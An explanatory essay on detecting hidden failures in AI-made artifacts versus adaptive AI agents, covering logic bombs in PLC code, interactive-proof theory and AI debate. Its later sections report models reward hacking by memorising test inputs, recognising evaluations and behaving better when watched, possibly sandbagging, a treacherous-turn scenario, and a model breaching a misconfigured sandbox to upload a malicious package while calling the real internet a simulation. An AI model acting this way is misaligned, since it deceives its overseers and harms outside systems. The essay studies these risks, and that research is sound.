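# Finding hidden failures in fixed AI-made artifacts and in adaptive AI agents

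## What separates a fixed artifact from an adaptive agent?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can make a finished product or act as an agent. An engineer can ask a model to write control software, or can put the model in charge of the machinery and let it decide what to do for as long as it runs. Either choice can cause harm long after the last test, through behaviour that no test revealed. Software engineers have looked for such behaviour in programs for decades. AI safety researchers also worry about it in systems that act on their own, which are harder to test because a capable system may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. A finished program's text stays the same however closely anyone examines it, which is a reason to think that hidden dangers are easier to find in finished products than in agents.

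An *artifact* is a finished product of an AI, such as a program, a design, a plan or a set of trained weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a neural network behaves). Its content is final before anyone inspects it. An *adaptive agent* is an AI system that keeps choosing actions based on what it observes, including any signs of inspection. The *author* is the AI or person that produced the artifact. The *inspector* is the person, program or other AI that examines an artifact or agent for problems.

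A *hidden failure* is harmful behaviour, intended or not, that does not show in the trials an artifact or agent has passed. Its *trigger* is whatever sets it off, whether an input, a date or a circumstance. A *backdoor* is a hidden failure that someone planted on purpose to go off on a trigger. Most of these ideas are older than AI-written software. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, separates a fault (the underlying cause) from an error (the wrong internal state that the fault produces) and a failure (the moment when the service itself goes wrong). A fault can lie dormant until a particular input activates it, and the paper's term for this input, "activation pattern", means the same as "trigger".

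Inspection includes both reading a thing and running it. A *trial* means running it and watching what it does. How much an inspector can do depends on access, which is usually described in terms from software testing. *Black-box access* lets the inspector choose inputs and see the outputs. *White-box access* gives full access to the internals, which for a neural network means seeing the weights and the intermediate values it computes, and being able to retrain it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explain that an AI system accepts so many possible inputs that a black-box tester has to guess which ones are relevant, which is an unreliable way to find a backdoor.

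### A gate on a reservoir

Suppose a water company needs something to operate a reservoir gate, releasing water before the level becomes dangerous and holding it back otherwise.

In version A, an AI writes a program for the job. The company's engineers load it onto a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. The program keeps the water at the right level, but it also contains a condition that opens the gate fully on 1 March 2031. The engineers test it for a month in 2027 and see nothing wrong.

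In version B, the company puts an AI agent in control of the gate. Every few minutes, the agent reads the water level, the weather forecast and messages from the control room, and decides how far to open the gate. It also does well for a month. One day in 2031, it opens the gate fully.

The harm in the example is real, though modest by the standards of AI risk. Hackers opened a flood gate at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, in April 2025 and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone detected the attack, according to Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025).

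Version A is close to current practice. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had six language models write controller programs for 100 simulated industrial tasks. Security researchers call a planted condition like the one in the gate program a ladder logic bomb, after the diagram language in which engineers write many PLC programs. In *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) describe it as ordinary control code that waits for a trigger and then delivers a harmful payload. Such code passes commissioning tests because its writer chose a trigger that stays inactive in normal operation.

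Code set to cause harm on a future date is already in circulation. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages in a public library of code for Microsoft's .NET platform. In the database packages, every query made after a set date (8 August 2027 in one, 29 November 2028 in others) has about a one-in-five chance of killing the program that made it. The harmful code is roughly 20 lines among thousands that work as advertised. Another of the nine targets industrial controllers (PLCs). It causes crashes from the start, and after 30 to 90 minutes, longer than a quick installation test would last, it also makes about 80% of write commands fail silently.

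Version B is at an earlier stage, though researchers are building towards it. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language model receives forecasts of water-treatment tank levels and proposes how much to drain and for how long. *MARLIN* (2025) describes a year-long simulation of reservoirs in California and the Colorado and Columbia river basins, in which a language model guided agents trained by reward and penalty.

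Both versions could use the same AI. Eric Drexler's essay on how to organise AI for large tasks contrasts a single agent, whose plans are internal and possibly unreadable, with an "open agency", in which models write out many proposals, other systems and people compare them, and most are discarded. Drexler stresses that an arbitrarily capable model can fill any role in an open agency. So version A does not assume a weaker or more trustworthy AI than version B. The versions differ in what the company receives and when.

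In version A, the dangerous condition exists on the day the engineers take delivery, but in version B there may be no such condition anywhere. The agent may decide to open the gate in 2031 because of something it has seen by then, or it may have been waiting to open it. *Treacherous Turn*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines a treacherous turn as a hypothetical event in which an advanced AI that has been feigning good aims out of weakness turns on humanity once it can do so without risk. Such an agent would act not on a set date but when it judged, from the evidence it had seen, that nobody could stop it any more.

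A program can also test for signs of inspection. But its author had to choose that test in advance, without seeing what this inspector would do, and write it into the code, which the inspector may read.

Real cases often combine fixed artifacts with adaptive agents. *Neuro-Agentic Control* confines the language model to a fixed output format with physically meaningful quantities, so that a person can check each proposal. Each one is then a small artifact, although the system that keeps producing proposals is an agent.

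### The argument

The case for an advantage on the inspector's side has four steps.

1. The artifact's content is fixed before anyone inspects it.
2. What the artifact does later depends only on that content and on what it meets.
3. The inspector can see all of the content.
4. So any delayed failure is there to be found.

"What it meets" has to include sensor values, clock readings, hardware faults and random numbers, such as those that determine whether a query crashes in the packages Pandya describes.

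The argument is attractive for version A, and it relies heavily on reading the program. If the gate opens on 1 March 2031 and stays open, one trial with the controller's clock set to 2040 may be enough to expose the problem. But if the gate opens only for a single minute that day, a tester who doesn't know the date would have to check about 10.5 million minutes to cover twenty years, and many times more combinations if the failure also requires a particular water level. An inspector who reads the program can skip these trials because the date is written in it.

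The argument has trouble with version B because the agent has not yet made the decision that matters. The agent does run on trained weights, which may well be fixed, and its decisions follow from those weights and its inputs, so the line between artifact and agent is less sharp than the example suggests. But this helps the argument little, because the inputs now include years of messages and events as well as the inspector's own conduct, and the weights are a mass of numbers with no line about a gate or a date.

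Even for plain artifacts, each step can give way.

Repeated submission undermines premise 1, that the content is fixed before inspection. Suppose the engineers reject the gate program, explain why, and receive a new one, and this happens fifty times. Each version is fixed when it arrives, but the author can change the next one in response to the rejection, which gives the author some of the agent's ability to respond. The version that finally gets through is shaped partly by what the engineers missed in the earlier ones.

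Premise 2, which ties later behaviour to the content and what it meets, is much less useful when a program takes inputs at run time. If the gate program fetches a schedule from a remote server each morning, the premise is still true, but someone reading the program can learn only that the gate will follow whatever schedule it receives. A program that consults a language model while it runs is even closer to version B.

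Premise 3, that the inspector can see all of the content, fails whenever the author or vendor grants only black-box access. It can also fail without anyone noticing. PLC programs bundle some of their logic into function blocks, and Dantas and colleagues found that existing checkers for ladder diagrams dropped the contents of these blocks when translating a program for analysis. In the dataset they examined, the malicious logic was inside the blocks, so the checkers could not distinguish sound programs from sabotaged ones, even though the engineers had every line of both.

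Opacity and size don't contradict any of the three premises, but they can keep an inspector from finding a failure that is present. An inspector may have all of a network's weights and no idea what they do together. A team may be able to understand any line of a million-line program but only have time to read ten thousand of them.

### Present, findable and found

The phrase "there to be found" can carry three claims of very different strength.

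The weakest claim is that the failure is already present at the time of inspection, because the content ensures that harm will follow if certain circumstances arise later. This follows from premises 1 and 2, and it is hardly in doubt for version A. The older term for such a failure is a dormant fault.

A stronger claim is that the failure is *findable* in principle, meaning that some procedure would expose it, given the full content and unlimited time. Premise 3 is necessary for this claim but does not guarantee it, because someone can see the full content without being able to work out its consequences. The claim is plausible for a PLC, whose memory is finite, so a computer with enough time could step through every state the controller can reach. The four steps do not establish whether the claim extends to all programs or to trained weights, which is a mathematical question.

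A water company cares whether a real inspector will *find* the failure at a cost the company can afford, and the four steps don't take cost into account.

A checker can have a program's full text and still run out of time before it finds a hidden failure, as the results of Dantas and colleagues show. Their checker looks for bombs by searching for a sequence of inputs that would drive the program into a forbidden state. If it finds one, that sequence is the trigger. If it proves that no such sequence exists, the program is free of that kind of bomb, however long it runs. On one public collection of water-treatment programs, the checker caught 149 of 150 bombs and raised no false alarms. A later version of the collection added bombs built on nonlinear arithmetic, and detection fell to 49% because the underlying solver ran out of time.

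Trials have a similar limit. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive when nobody can reliably reproduce the conditions that activate it. They put most of the faults that survive development in large, complex software in this class, because activation depends on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. An engineer can see such a failure and still be unable to find its cause.

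Keeping the three claims apart also helps a defender decide what to do. Better tools, more inspectors or a smaller program will help when a failure can be found, but only with a lot of work. If the failure is present but can't be found, more effort of the same kind is wasted, and the company would do better to refuse artifacts of that type or limit the damage they can do.

### Failures that nobody planned

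Hidden failures can arise without anyone intending harm. Avižienis and colleagues list mistakes and bad decisions as non-malicious faults, alongside malicious ones such as logic bombs. Faults of either kind can lie dormant and can go undetected in acceptance tests.

AI authors can also produce such faults in large numbers. If a developer keeps whichever program passes the tests, the process selects for passing the tests, and anything they do not measure can go wrong. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Coding agents worked to pass a visible set of tests, which checked features one at a time. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. The agents nearly always got top marks on the visible tests. They scored lower on the hidden tests, by at most 21 percentage points for tasks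 under 10,000 lines of code and by as much as 100 points for some tasks over 25,000 lines.

Zhao and colleagues call this shortfall reward hacking. The term fits some cases, such as an agent that delivered a 2,900-line "compiler" that had simply memorised the test inputs. But much of the shortfall looks more like ordinary bad engineering, since features work alone but fail to share data, and weaker models had larger shortfalls. The motive makes little difference to an inspector, because either way the program passed its tests and would have failed in use.

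Unplanned failures can be harder to spot on the page than planted ones, because there may be no suspicious line. Kim and colleagues describe a program that tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time, and then raises the lift. When the gripper is slow, though still within its permitted range, the lift goes up without the workpiece because the program is missing a check. A gate program could have the same defect if it allowed thirty seconds for the gate to shut and the gate took forty in freezing weather. A cold night would then trigger the failure without anyone having planned it.

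Finding a missing check requires a *specification*, an exact statement of what the artifact is supposed to do, and the specification can also be wrong. In another case that Kim and colleagues report, an AI system wrote both a handling program and the properties for checking it. The program passed the check, but the program and the properties relied on the same misreading of a sensor. Both required confirmation that the receiver had the workpiece before the machine released it. The equipment could give that confirmation only after the release, so the machine waited for a signal that could never come.

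## Does having to commit in advance help the inspector in theory?

A wrong specification can defeat any inspector, so we assume for now that the specification is right and that the inspector knows exactly which claim to check. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have an exact way to ask how much it helps the inspector if the other side must settle all its answers before the questioning starts. They found that it does help, but under conditions that few real artifacts meet.

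### One prover who can adapt

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier questions a prover to find out whether a statement is true. The verifier can toss coins but has only polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the statement. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. A method of questioning works if some prover can get the verifier to accept a true statement almost every time, and no prover can get it to accept a false one except with a tiny probability, below 2^−n in the usual definition. The verifier stands for the inspector, and the prover for an author or agent that the inspector can't match and doesn't trust.

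In one example, a map has 2^100 countries, too many to list, and a short program works out which of them share a border. The prover claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The verifier picks a border at random, asks for the colours of the two countries, and repeats this a few hundred times.

An adaptive prover can easily lie about a map that has no valid colouring. When asked about a border, it names different colours for the two countries and remembers them in case either country comes up again. Its answers will look fine unless the questions happen to cover a part of the map that can't be coloured.

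Cleverer questions can trap even an adaptive prover. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found a way to check enormous sums, and Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, describe a variant of it. The prover claims that a certain polynomial in m variables, added up over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1, comes to a total a. With 30 variables the sum has over a billion terms, so the verifier can't add it up. Instead:

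1. The prover writes down a polynomial in one variable, which is supposed to be the sum with the first variable left open.
2. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and at 1 add up to a.
3. The verifier picks a random number r. The prover must now defend the polynomial's value at r, which is a claim about a sum with one variable fewer.
4. The two repeat this until no variables remain, and the verifier checks the last value by putting the random numbers into the original formula.

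If the total a is false, the prover has to write a false polynomial to pass step 2. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at at most d points, so the false one is almost certainly wrong at a random r, and the prover then has a new false claim to defend. With 30 variables, degree 3 and random numbers drawn from a million possible values, a lying prover goes undetected with probability at most 90 in a million. The prover has to commit to the polynomial before learning r, because a prover who already knew r could choose a false polynomial that is right at r.

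Shamir used this technique to show that a verifier can check the answer to every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is working out who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

One adaptive prover can't help the verifier solve problems outside PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory. *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Bouland, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that because the prover sees the whole conversation, we can find its best strategy by working backwards and choosing one message at a time. A computer can do this with polynomial memory by trying the replies one after another and reusing the space. This limit is part of the result IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with an interactive proof.

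### Answers fixed before the questions

In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser asked what changes if the prover has to fix every possible answer before the questioning starts. The prover then amounts to a fixed table, called an oracle, with one answer for each question the verifier could ask. The table may be exponentially long, but the verifier can look up only a polynomial number of entries. As before, some table must convince the verifier if the statement is true, and no table may do so if it is false, except with tiny probability.

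In the map example, the table lists one colour for each country. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border in the table has the same colour on both sides, and the prover can't move that clash to another border after seeing which one the verifier checks.

Fortnow and colleagues' central result, Theorem 3.1, is that a verifier with a fixed table can check exactly the same statements as a verifier who questions several provers that can't communicate. They compare the provers to two bank-robbery suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Separation helps innocent suspects because their stories will match even though they can't confer.

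The first half replaces separated provers with a table. Each prover's reply can depend only on the statement and the messages it has received, so an author can list in advance each prover's reply to every possible run of messages. The verifier then looks up replies in the table instead of asking the provers. A dishonest table is no more likely to fool the verifier than dishonest provers are, because they could read their replies from the same table.

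The second half replaces a table with separated provers. Fortnow and colleagues used a large crowd of provers and put each question to a random group of them, rejecting unless the whole group agreed. Babai and colleagues give a simpler version with two provers:

1. The verifier puts all its questions to the first prover.
2. It picks one of those questions at random and puts it to the second prover.
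3. It rejects if the two answers differ.

The second prover sees only one question, so its answer can't depend on the others, and its possible answers form a fixed table. If the first prover departs from that table on even one of 100 questions, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of picking that question and detecting the mismatch. If the first prover never departs from the table, the verifier has in effect consulted the table. A prover that departs from the table in every run has only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of going undetected for 1,000 runs. This holds even if the provers confer between runs, as long as they can't confer during one.

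The theorem means that an inspector can get the benefit of commitment in two ways. The inspector can receive something whose content is already final, or question several copies of an adaptive system in isolation, so that no copy can adapt its answer to what the others have heard.

### How much more the verifier can check

Babai and colleagues proved that fixed answers take the verifier from PSPACE to *NEXP*, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a certificate that may be exponentially long and that a computer could check in exponential time. A list of colours for all 2^100 countries is such a certificate. In symbols, MIP = NEXP, where MIP is the class of problems that several separated provers can establish. Babai and colleagues attribute the apparently huge increase in power to a "seemingly slight difference", whether the answers are fixed or adaptive.

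Fortnow and colleagues had already shown that the verifier can't decide problems outside NEXP. A machine for NEXP problems can guess the entire table, run the verifier on every possible sequence of coin tosses, and count how often it accepts. Guessing the whole table takes a lot of computation, but the method for one adaptive prover, which works out the best reply for each conversation separately, is no longer valid. Bouland and colleagues point out that two different conversations may look the same to one of the separated provers, which must then give the same reply in both. Choosing the replies separately will break that rule, so the whole strategy has to be chosen at once.

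Every PSPACE problem is also in NEXP, so commitment never hurts the verifier here. It strictly helps if NEXP is larger than PSPACE, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved, even after a year in which AI systems solved many old problems in the field. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), a blog post that the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in October, still treats the difference as a belief. In November, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, is still open, and Fortnow knows of no good approach to it (Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

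Newer evidence comes from an artificial setting in which the verifier and the provers can all look things up in a shared, exponentially large body of data. Bouland and colleagues constructed such data so that one adaptive prover can't establish certain answers that a quantum computer finds quickly. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that separated provers can establish those answers whatever the shared data. Together the two papers give the first setting of this kind in which fixed answers provably let the verifier check more than adaptive ones do, and they answer a question from Fortnow's 1989 thesis. They don't settle the ordinary case without shared data, because adding shared data can change which results hold, and even IP = PSPACE fails for some choices of data.

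With a fixed table of answers, a verifier can check solutions to problems that it provably could not solve alone, because some NEXP problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Babai and colleagues note that proving the same for a single adaptive prover would require first proving that some PSPACE problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

### Why the format matters

Fixing the colour table for the map in advance stops the prover from moving an error, but the error may still be too small to find. A bad table may contain a single clash among more than 2^100 borders, and a few hundred random questions will almost certainly miss it. Babai and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier won't notice slight changes in a table.

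They solve this by requiring a table whose entries are the values of a low-degree polynomial. A false table in this format has to be wrong in many places. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once, so tables listing their heights at the same million points must differ in at least 999,999 places. The verifier first spot-checks that the table is close to the required format. It then tests the claim against the one polynomial that fits, which is still uniquely determined even if up to a quarter of the entries are wrong.

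The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") helps in the same way with proofs of ordinary length. It concerns NP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. As Fortnow and colleagues report, Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy showed that every such proof can be rewritten so that a verifier can check it by reading a constant number of bits, however long the proof is. If the statement is true, a correct rewritten proof always passes. If it is false, anything the author writes fails with probability at least one half, so twenty independent checks leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting it. The rewritten proof is longer than the original, but only polynomially.

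Two records with the same content can differ greatly in how easy they are to check. Aaronson and colleagues needed a table from which a verifier could check each step of a quantum computation. They arranged the information as a tree of conditional probabilities, which let the verifier draw a random outcome with the right probability after only a few lookups. Their tests don't work on the more obvious layout, which lists one number for every possible outcome.

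An ordinary program has no such format. Like a table, it gives a fixed output for each combination of inputs and internal state, but its author can change one output without changing the others. The reservoir program that opens the gate for one minute in twenty years differs from a sound program only in that minute. These theorems therefore show what an inspector can verify when the author has to supply evidence in a format chosen to expose errors. They don't show that an inspector can find a hidden failure in any artifact that arrives. A company can apply the theorems by refusing anything that comes without the evidence, so that a dishonest author gains nothing by withholding it.

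Producing the evidence can take an honest author a lot of computation. The theory allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real author has. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation the prover needs for problems in PSPACE that take up to roughly n^(log n) steps. For these, the prover's running time is only polynomial in the time needed to solve the problem, and the verifier still runs in polynomial time. However, this result is for interactive proofs, and it does not cover harder problems in PSPACE.

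### Checking a program's answers

Blum and Kannan applied the same ideas to programs. In their *program checking*, the table is the program being checked. In the definition given by Fortnow and colleagues, a checker receives a program P, which is supposed to solve a certain problem, and one input x. It may also run P on other inputs. If P is right on every input, the checker almost always reports "correct". If P is wrong on x, the checker almost always reports that P is faulty. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, either report is acceptable.

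A well-known checker tests whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the program says they differ, the checker tosses a coin to pick G or H, scrambles the labels of the one it picked, and asks the program whether the result matches G. If the networks really differ, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the coin picked G. If they are the same, the scrambled copy doesn't reveal which one the coin picked, so no program can do better than guess. After twenty rounds, the chance that a wrong answer goes undetected is about one in a million. If the program says the networks match, the checker uses it to build the matching labels point by point and then tests them directly.

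This kind of checker checks one answer at a time. A program with a trigger would pass every check until the trigger appeared, when the checker would catch the wrong answer as the program gave it. This helps if someone can still stop the answer from taking effect. Self-correcting programs also recover the right answer. The checker doesn't need a list of possible triggers or have to read the program.

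But checkers exist only for problems with a suitable mathematical structure. Blum and Kannan proved that a problem has a checker if both its "yes" and its "no" answers have fixed-table proofs in which an honest table contains only solutions to the problem itself. Deciding how much water to release from a reservoir isn't such a problem. A checker also treats the program as a fixed function. If the program stores earlier questions, it no longer acts as a fixed table, so the inspector has to restart it from the same state before each question.

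### Cross-examination in AI debate

AI safety researchers ran into the same problem with *debate*, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who knows less than either. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a polynomial-time judge can decide any PSPACE problem this way if both debaters play perfectly. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated short but tricky physics problems. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

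It was hard to hold dishonest debaters to a definite claim. One argued that when air escapes from a large bubble inside an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step was attacked, and the switch was hard to explain to a judge in a few words.

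To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't adjust its answer to the current line of attack. A dishonest debater must then either settle the details of its argument at the start, which lets the honest debater go straight to the flaw, or give inconsistent answers, which the honest debater can quote to the judge.

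They illustrate the mechanism with a computation of 2^n steps whose intermediate states are too long for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims a false final result. Without cross-examination, it can describe the halfway state vaguely, then reinterpret that description to suit whichever half its opponent challenges. Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask earlier copies of the dishonest one for any single digit of any state. If the copies answer consistently, their answers form a complete record of the computation with at least one wrong step. The honest debater can find that step by repeated halving, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. If the answers are inconsistent, asking the same question several times will expose a contradiction.

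Copies that can't communicate play the same role as the separated provers in Theorem 3.1, and the theoretical gain is the same, from PSPACE to NEXP. There is much less evidence that this helps in practice. Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in their own practice debates, but the most serious of the unsolved problems they list is that the theory assumes the honest debater can find the flaw in a wrong argument. In one of their debates, the honest side was fairly sure that an argument from fluid dynamics was wrong but couldn't say where.

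When the honest debater can find the flaw, the judge has very little to do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study a simpler arrangement, which they also call cross-examination. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other then points to a wrong step. The judge reads only which step it is and whether it follows from its inputs. For a calculation with about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits. The method uses no copies, so it doesn't reach NEXP, but the written record can't change once the challenger starts looking for mistakes. An inspector with a finished artifact is in a similar position to the judge if a rival AI is able and willing to find the fault.

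### What random trials can find

Many inspectors have neither a special format nor a capable rival to help them, so they test the artifact on a sample of inputs. If a fraction p of the possible inputs causes a failure, the chance that n independent random trials all miss it is (1−p)^n.

| Share of inputs that trigger the failure | Random trials | Chance of hitting it at least once |
|---|---|---|
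| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 95% |
| one minute in twenty years | 3,000 | about 0.03% |
| one minute in twenty years | 31.5 million | about 95% |
| one input in 2^64 | 2^30 (about a billion) | about 6 in 10^11 |

If each random trial has probability p of exposing a failure, an inspector needs about 3/p trials to cut the chance of missing it to 5%. That is manageable for common faults but hopeless when an author has deliberately made the trigger rare. For example, a 64-bit trigger is only eight characters of text, but an inspector running a billion random trials a second would need about 400 years for an even chance of hitting it.

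The value of p depends on both the artifact and how the inspector draws the trials. In the time-delayed database packages that Pandya described, p is zero while the clock shows today's date, so no number of queries will reveal anything. If the inspector sets the clock past the trigger date, p rises to about one in five, and 14 queries leave less than a 5% chance of seeing no crash. An inspector who can guess the type of trigger gains far more from changing the conditions than from adding trials.

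The formula also assumes that the author didn't know the trials in advance. An author who has the list of 3,000 test inputs can write a program that works perfectly on those, fails on all others, and is certain to pass. The coding agent that delivered a "compiler" with memorised test inputs did much the same. Engineers should therefore choose the tests after receiving the program, using a random process that the author couldn't have predicted. They should also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the delivered file to confirm that they install the version they tested.

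The verifier who picks r only after seeing the prover's polynomial follows the same rule. With a single prover, timing matters more than secrecy. Bouland and colleagues rely on an older result of Goldwasser and Sipser, which converts any interactive proof into one where the verifier's messages are only fresh coin tosses that the prover can see. Seeing them doesn't help the prover, because the verifier makes each toss only after the prover has committed to its previous reply.

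This rule is easy to follow for a finished artifact because the inspector has the whole artifact before the first test exists. The protection lasts for only one delivery, so the engineers need to draw new tests for every resubmission.

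## What can an agent do to hide a failure that a finished artifact cannot?

Drawing the tests after delivery protects an inspector much less against an agent than against a finished artifact, because the agent chooses each action after seeing the test. The gate agent in version B can put off its decision until 2031, when it will know things that nobody knows today.

### Waiting for information that doesn't exist yet

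Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the classic statement of the treacherous turn, as Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. While an AI is too weak to turn on people, it has good reason to behave well whether its aims are good or bad, so an inspector can learn little about its aims from its good behaviour.

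Suppose the gate agent would open the gate only if the manual override were out of service and the one operator who could repair it were away. In 2027 nobody knows whether or when that will happen. Version A's author would have had to think of that combination beforehand, but the agent only has to notice the opportunity when two messages from the control room happen to reveal it.

There is little evidence that treacherous turns arise on their own in simple learning systems. Ashcraft and colleagues used reward and penalty to train neural networks on a small game in which an agent collects jewels for a shopkeeper, who rewards it and can punish it. Partway through, the agent receives a weapon that lets it remove the shopkeeper and take the rewards directly. An earlier program had learned to betray the shopkeeper, but only by memorising an exact sequence of moves, and it failed if the starting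 position changed. The neural networks never learned to betray the shopkeeper, because they stopped exploring once they could do his task, even though betrayal would have brought more reward.

The researchers produced the behaviour only by training the agent to do it, with the weapon as the trigger. One such agent then cooperated in all 100 games without the weapon, attacked in all 100 with it, and switched correctly in 88 of 100 when the weapon arrived midway. This is closer to a failure planted in the weights than to a betrayal the agent worked out for itself. But a small network that learns by trial and error has to try betrayal by chance before it can learn to prefer it, and a language model may not have to, because it can reason about things it has never tried.

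### Recognising a test

An agent that waits for an opportunity also has to tell a real one from a staged one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American companies scored higher than its predecessors.

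Models' internal activity also seems to differ between test prompts and real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses this activity to tell the two apart, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale for all six models studied. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models with public weights, recognition of tests improves predictably with size.

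Models often mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute had four models act as research assistants at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The researchers found no sabotage by any model.

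Souly and colleagues also made their simulation more realistic by copying the tools and message patterns of a real coding assistant. The models had trouble telling the simulation from real use on ordinary tasks, and even the best identified the test in a pair only 62% of the time. They still recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily. A water company would have the same difficulty. It can replay genuine sensor data to the gate agent, but a message that the override is broken and everyone has gone home is suspicious however well the company fakes it.

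There are signs that recognising a test now changes what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

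Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, found similar evidence. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Another forum writer, cheema (2026), objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

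An agent that recognizes a test can distort the result without intending to deceive. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes a study in which models respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the six models mentioned being tested in 57% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, and their success rates were 10 to 37 percentage points lower in the tests. Much seemed to depend on what a model thought the test was for. When models correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because a warning then looked like part of the attack.

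This makes low rates of misbehaviour in simulations hard to interpret. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them an incentive to sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, often because they put too much weight on playing a role or reaching a goal. Making the scenarios more realistic and removing nudges towards misbehaviour tended to bring the rate close to zero. This is mildly reassuring, since greater realism should have raised the rate if the models had been behaving well only because they recognised the simulation.

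But repeated tests wouldn't expose a very patient agent. Suppose the gate agent mistakes one staged opportunity in twenty for a real one, and acts on it. A hundred independent tests would then have a more than 99% chance of catching it. The agent can avoid this by acting only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it. It would have to pass up nearly every real opportunity, but it needs only one. Souly and colleagues raise the same concern about their own results, noting that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident of escaping detection, or might wait for some other trigger.

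### Reacting, replanning and persuading

Unlike a program's author, an agent can respond to the inspector it actually meets. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that models understand their oversight better than researchers believe. A model might then deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so that the company releases it or monitors it less.

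A smaller effect of this kind has already appeared. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

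Investigators later restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and asked whether its actions might do real harm. It said they might in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the investigators described the question as private. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time.

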